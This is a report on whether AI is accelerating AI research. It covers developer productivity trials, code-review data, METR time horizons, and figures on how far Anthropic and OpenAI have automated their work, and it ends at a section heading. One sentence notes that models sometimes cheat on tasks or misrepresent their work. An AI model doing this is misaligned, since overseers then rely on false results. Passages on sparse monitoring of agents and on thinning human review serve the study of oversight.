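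Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but one check, which changes how they calculate the cost of compute, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical threshold of 1. They and Cunningham later wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

Theorists sometimes leave out compute limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that take over human researchers' work but excludes the compute they would need for experiments, with the caveat that a shortage of this compute could hold back progress.

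Better data would have to come from inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute research teams get, which would be expensive, or varying the amount of AI labour instead, which would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

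The managers' answers might not reveal much about σ. With the equal weights used in the table, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1 and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. With ten times as much labour, progress is 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1 and 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5, a difference that a well-designed trial might detect. No company could hire ten times as many good researchers for a trial, but a company could give some teams ten times as much AI labour as others.

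### Months of training

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, a laboratory would have to wait for its new models to finish training. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. GovAI reports that training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, a laboratory could complete the loop only about four times a year.

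Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow the loop without stopping it, because a laboratory can use some of its software gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the laboratory can use the same chips to train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Eth and Davidson give the example of a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, which could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

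Forethought's rough median estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the laboratory uses to halve its training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally larger when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. With GovAI's values for the growth model, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, so an extra one adds nearly 40 per cent to the time. If only one doubling were needed, the extra one would add 100 per cent.

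These figures assume that training runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over more of the research. If full automation came suddenly, while runs still took 100 days, the delay would be much longer. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, software efficiency doubles in about a month at the start and would reach infinity after five months without retraining, or 16 months with it. If runs take 30 days at the start, retraining about doubles the time. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or laboratories can make large gains without retraining.

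They can certainly make some gains that way, by giving an existing model better tools, extending the later and usually shorter stages of its training, or making it run faster. Eth and Davidson report that a single improvement of this kind often helps a model in a particular area as much as five times the training compute would. GovAI says that it is unclear how far such methods can go, and that it knows of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research.

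The calculation with six doublings also assumes that training time can keep shrinking. It probably has some minimum, which by Ord's argument would rule out vertical growth, but growth might still be worryingly fast. If runs shrank to a minimum of one month, and each new model was only twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would double 12 times a year. It currently doubles a little over three times a year, based on Ho's best guess of a tenfold annual gain.

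Experiments take time too, and some can't start until others have finished. These delays would remain even if better software let experiments use less computing power. In the comments under his post, Davidson doubts that they would stop progress from becoming ten times faster, because no field of science has yet reached the point where extra research effort was useless. The delays seem more likely to limit how sharply progress accelerates than to prevent acceleration.

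### Who decides what the chips are for

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped develop the Tülu 3 models, thinks lab research is messier than forecasts of an explosion assume. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), from his newsletter Interconnects, he criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI first doubles the speed of progress and eventually multiplies it by more than 100. He argues that this could happen only if the difficulty of writing code and using chips efficiently were all that held research back.

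In Lambert's experience, much of the progress comes from examining training data, building intuitions and sometimes risking a large run on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily raising a score. He expects AI to be good at rapid trial and error when there is a clear score to improve, but doubts that this leads to the kind of idea that made someone want to train GPT-3.

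Lambert also thinks companies are unlikely to give AI researchers "free rein" over billions of dollars' worth of chips. Compute is scarce at every leading laboratory, and most research compute goes toward fairly predictable gains for the next model. Serving customers requires the same chips. Lambert suggests watching how companies divide their compute between research and serving customers, because a company that expected a small increase in research to bring very rapid progress would put research first.

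OpenAI's hundredfold increase in compute for internal coding suggests that companies will reallocate chips quickly when AI proves useful. It doesn't show that AI systems choose which experiments to run, a decision Lambert expects companies to keep for people. But a company that saw a rival gain from giving AI more control would have a strong reason to do the same. A shortage of chips could delay that shift, because each experiment an AI system chose badly would displace one that a person thought worth running.

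## What do studies of programmers using AI show?

The best public evidence on whether AI makes the people who build it more productive comes from studies of programmers, whose work is more like a research engineer's than a research scientist's.

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to show cause and effect, because chance decides when people use AI. The early trials used artificial tasks. In one, which found a 56 per cent speed-up, programmers wrote a basic web server that had to pass automated tests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that most software development is nothing like this task, and that a language model has probably seen many similar programs in training.

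### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial on real tasks between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, then predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor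 with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, which is a task speed-up of about 0.84. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The true effect could therefore have been close to zero, but a large speed-up for these developers is very unlikely.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 per cent. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly accurate.

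Screen recordings show that with AI the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where an assistant was less useful.

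The programmers didn't have to use AI, so it is odd that allowing it slowed them down. They may have used it because they thought it was helping. They may also have accepted a slower pace because working with AI took less effort, as some of them reported.

Critics of the trial mostly attributed the slowdown to inexperience with Cursor. Only one developer had used it for more than about a week, and that developer was faster with AI. METR found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. With only 16 developers in the trial, neither argument is strong. Critics also noted that METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. The rate was the same with and without AI, but hourly pay might have slowed developers more when they used AI, because they could get distracted while waiting for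 answers.

The setting was also hard for AI. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, so developers could not give an agent a large job. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Models are now so much better that the trial is mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, but its finding about people's judgement is still important.

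### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

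The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

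Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine and a half hours each and two take one hour each, so her total falls from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22 per cent. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 5 per cent.

METR therefore thinks that its figures understate the benefit, although only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. The difference supports METR's explanation. Even 12 per cent is modest, though the tasks that developers withheld might have shown much larger gains.

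Task times had also become harder to measure and to compare with earlier ones, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

A new trial could assign everyone the same tasks, run for a shorter time at higher pay, or have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more developers might refuse to take part. METR also plans to rely more on questionnaires and records of how people use agents.

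### Felt speed and measured speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work instead, the median answer was a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording.

Looking back, the same people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

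The trial's developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people still overstated it by that factor, a reported gain of 2 times would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. There is no good reason to expect the factor to have stayed the same, though, and METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates of their own gains with measurements. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who might judge more accurately than the people doing the work.

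### A company that ordered a doubling

Other researchers compare programmers' records from before and after they started using AI. This avoids the problem of people who refuse to work without it, but the researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the programmers hadn't started using AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for others to check and merge into the shared code. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

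By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. To estimate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI tools with the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated a gain of 1.46 times from AI. About 12 per cent came when a developer first used it, and the rest built up with further use.

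The comparison misses anything that helped everyone at once, such as automated code review. He and colleagues therefore think AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and the full 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI, and two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

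The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet a company target. AI's tendency to write longer code may account for some of that growth, however. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. The gain was 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down on mature code.

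The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But developers only reverse mistakes that someone has noticed, and the checks had changed. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers also left written comments less often. Even if the checks had stayed the same, reversals would not capture code that works but is hard to maintain.

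Data from more companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

### From code to released software

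Merging twice as many code changes doesn't necessarily give customers twice as much useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI from lines of code to finished programs. They combined Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. A comparison with developers in the same year would have been misleading, because many of them might have been using AI privately. The researchers then measured how much each adopter's output had risen above its pre-adoption average 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and subtracted the change for the matched developer.

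The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, and was all that GitHub Copilot offered in 2022. Interactive agents edit and run code while the programmer supervises. Autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request. People who use autonomous agents usually use interactive ones too, so the study credits autonomous agents with the work submitted under an agent's own name, and interactive agents with the rest of the increase. The last column of the table is the sum of the three effects.

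| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

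Commits rose by about 180 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent. People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23 per cent rise. Even if that rise was entirely due to timing, most of the 109 per cent gain from interactive agents would remain.

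The averages give occasional hobbyists and full-time programmers equal weight. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active, who are probably more like engineers at an AI company. However, the most active developers are not necessarily the most skilled. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers through the end of 2024, in which the productivity gains went to experienced programmers.

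The two studies of records suggest different reasons why gains grow over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, gains grew with practice, and the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after new models came out. But by then few developers still worked without AI, so the test was weak. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Among early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, the gain did not grow. The reason matters for the loop because gains from practice should level off once people have learned a tool, whereas gains from better models could continue with each new one.

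The extra software doesn't seem to have many users. About 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The new apps might be worse, or there might be too many for people to discover.

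### Why the gain shrinks

Each stage between a line of code and a release needs some human work. Somebody has to check that the code does what it should, fit it together with other people's changes, and decide when the program is ready. Demirer and colleagues model each stage with the CES function, the same formula that Kwa used for researchers. They fit it to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. If people's effort at the later stages stays the same, the gain passes from one stage to the next as follows:

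gain at the next stage = [0.75 × (gain at this stage)^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human work. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. According to the formula, this should multiply files by 1.54, commits by 1.30 and releases by 1.09. The measured factors were 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent.

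Agents did better than this because they also help with later stages, for instance by preparing whole pull requests. So the loss should shrink as models take over more of the checking and assembly.

The number of releases may also understate the gain, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one, and some projects publish new versions on a fixed schedule. The increase in lines of code probably overstates the gain, because agents write longer programs. Some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 times may therefore come from what the study counts rather than from bottlenecks.

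### Would an AI laboratory lose as much?

An AI laboratory can skip some of these stages. Code for an experiment may run only once, for the person who asked for it, so it doesn't have to go through an app store and needs less polish than a public release. The laboratory also releases few models, each combining the results of many experiments, so the number of releases would be a poor measure of its progress. A better measure would be how many useful findings make it into the next model.

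But research also has stages that faster coding doesn't speed up, such as waiting for computing power and judging results. If σ for AI research were also 0.25, and coding had taken half of a researcher's time, an eightfold task speed-up on coding would give a researcher uplift of about 2. Instant coding would give at most 2.5. These figures are much higher than the 1.3 for releases, partly because the calculation treats everything apart from coding as a single stage and assumes researchers can move the time saved on coding to that stage.

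Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5 for researchers at Anthropic, which would allow a higher ceiling. The estimate of 0.25 comes from people who used autocomplete to write public software in 2022, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory with modern agents. It is still a reason not to assume that the extra code is as valuable as the old code.

None of these studies measured research results, and none of their data go beyond spring 2026. They support the claim that AI now helps programmers produce more code, but not any particular figure for researcher uplift. Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials that would give some research teams more AI labour than others. These could provide such a figure, but discoveries are much harder to score than bug fixes.

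AI developers may already be relaxing code review, one of the later stages. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found signs of AI-written code in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such signs, the same as in early 2024. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate of human review fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. Public repositories may not reflect how companies treat their private code. If AI laboratories are relaxing review there too, it could slow them less than it slows other software companies, but they would risk basing their next experiments on results that nobody has checked.

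## How much of AI research can models do on their own?

The feedback strength rises towards 1 as models take over whole research tasks instead of helping people with them. What models can do without help is therefore more relevant to the comparison with the internet than how fast people write code with them.

### How researchers test autonomy

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, was an early test comparing AI agents with experts given the same number of hours. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster, and each attempt gets a score instead of a pass or fail. With two hours, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high. The agents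 tried ideas much faster, but the experts made better use of extra time. Those scores are long out of date, but they show that the time limit can determine whether agents or experts do better.

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) then proposed a measure that covers both short and long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

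P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50 per cent. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its "80 per cent horizon" is therefore half an hour.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can keep working. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. In early 2025, Ziegler and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

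Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people who do them have never seen the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. Models do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

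A model with a 50 per cent success rate can still fail some tasks every time. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such a model again would not help with the tasks it always fails, so people in a laboratory that used it would still have to do them.

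### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, the tests were becoming too easy for the best models. METR (2026) had just enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, mostly with similar results. That January, the best measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20 per cent chance that it would pass about 40. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

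If a model passes almost every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task tested, and small changes to the fitted curve change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. To time three people on each of ten week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 1,200 hours of skilled work, and it would get no completion time from anyone who gave up. For many of the longest tasks, it has relied on estimates of how long a person would take.

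On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The assessment leaves out any stronger models that companies use internally.

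Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. The length of task that models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. Cotra had thought it only 20 per cent likely that this length would exceed 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of December.

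METR also tested judgement, with much worse results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of METR's job, so the first test is close to real AI research. It is striking that models that can do a week's engineering produced no useful ideas, even though human researchers also have plenty of ideas that their colleagues reject.

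### How reliable are the horizons?

Outside researchers have found METR's trend more reliable than its individual numbers. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 per cent. Including people's failed attempts, which suggest that a task is harder than the successful times imply, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

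A consistent error in the human times could matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows.

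Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looks. Recent growth is less affected, because the best models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that length difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes.

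### How much real work companies hand over

Test results don't show what companies trust models to do. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent, for August 2026, comes from an index of its own research and engineering. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how the company built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude graded how automated it was.

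The grades follow a scale devised by Epoch AI, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request and people only supervise, and at AL5, AI works without any human involvement. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, and more than 90 per cent involved at least close collaboration with it. None of the work reached AL5. According to IT之家, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February.

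If the 26 per cent of work led by Claude used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, they could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much, all else being equal. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and the sample comes from a month when AI had already changed what people worked on. Another weakness is that Claude did the grading, although the rise from 1 per cent is too large for small grading errors to explain.

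In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and doesn't say what share of research the system does, so the announcement doesn't establish that OpenAI's models do such work routinely, though people often read it that way.

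OpenAI published more detailed results on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Chan and colleagues had found little evidence on whether AI could monitor training, and the result on training-run checks helps to fill that gap. The failure rate on inference coding is a reason not to assume that all programming is the easy part of AI research to automate.

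### Why the test results look so much better

The best models succeed about half the time on METR's tasks that would take a person a week. On OpenAI's real research tasks, they succeed nearly half the time when the work would take a person two to four hours, less than a tenth as long.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared estimates of models' horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time. He found that the horizons some forecasters estimate from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lambert criticised, were more than 100 times too long.

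Part of the gap probably comes from the way METR times its tasks. A newcomer might need two days for something that an OpenAI engineer who knows the code does in three hours, and METR would count it as a two-day task. Real work also depends on things nobody has written down, and it rarely comes with an automatic test. Staff may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down.

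If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay automation but not prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, models would reach a given horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on the test. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep growing. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to predict the date of full automation from METR's chart.

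The slow growth in OpenAI's horizon and the leap in Anthropic's index could both be accurate, even if the two companies' models are improving at the same rate. If much of a laboratory's work consists of short tasks, a modest gain in reliability could lead people who had been working alongside the model to leave many of these tasks to it at once. The share of work handed over would then jump, even though the longest tasks models could manage had hardly changed.

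### Which measures of automation are public

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed measures that would give outsiders more information about AI R&D. Some track how much of it companies have automated, some track the pace of AI progress, and the rest concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They recommend using the measures together because each has weaknesses. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

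Companies and outside groups have since published figures for several of them, although not always in the form that the paper proposed.

| Proposed measure | What is public by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on R&D tasks | METR's time horizons, and OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks |
| Randomised trials with people and AI | METR's trials with open-source developers |
| Surveys of staff | Results from Anthropic and OpenAI |
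| How researchers divide their time | Data from OpenAI, since November |
| How companies divide compute | Anthropic's split between safety and other AI R&D, for one week in July |
| Share of R&D spending that goes on capital instead of labour | OpenAI's use of agents compared with its labour costs, which covers only part of this |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | No standard figures; GovAI wants governments to consider requiring them |

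The data on time and spending come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report with the same main title. It also tracks lines of code, experiments and researchers' views of AI. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on agents.

Anthropic's split of compute is harder to interpret. The company points out that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

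Anthropic has also published figures on oversight. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and, according to IT之家, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. People therefore check very little of the agents' activity individually, and these figures don't measure how many mistakes both systems miss. Chan and colleagues suggest examining past work to see how often errors escaped review, though they rank this among the most demanding measures to collect.

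In September, GovAI still described companies' voluntary reporting as "incomplete and uneven". Each company can choose its own definitions, so Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's 46 per cent are not comparable. The first is a share of all the work in the index, and the second is a success rate on tasks of a certain length.

### Open-ended problems and slow answers

Models are strongest where they can practise with quick and reliable feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. A laboratory can test thousands of versions of a program in a day,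 but it might need a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and it can only try a few.

Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks. Their poor performance is consistent with OpenAI's account of its own research, in which people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge an experiment or stop it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says even that system would work under human supervision.

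Some evidence suggests that models are gaining research judgement. GovAI cites cases in which they found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem, or better predicted which next step in a project was worth taking. In an early demonstration, an automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. The first two tasks were narrow, with answers someone could check, and the workshop's standard for acceptance was fairly low. These results don't show that a model could decide what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

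Models also fail at some well-defined work. According to GovAI, GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced staff had solved in hours or days. Models sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. This is especially harmful when results are slow to check, because months of work could rest on a false result before anyone noticed.

AI research may still be easier to automate than most other sciences, since a model can change a training method, run a small test and see the effect without waiting for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. How much easier depends on how many of the important questions small tests can answer. If people used to spend a tenth of their research time choosing directions and deciding which results to believe, and models now did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would limit each person to ten times as much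 research as before.

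## Has AI progress inside the leading laboratories already sped up?

If AI is making researchers at the leading companies much more productive, those companies' models should be improving faster than they used to. Outsiders can check this only roughly, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them.

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside group, look further. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR called it highly uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

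### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

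Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to. METR therefore had to judge them from records. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Those dates let METR put models the public has never seen on the same timeline as released ones.

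### A steeper line on the index

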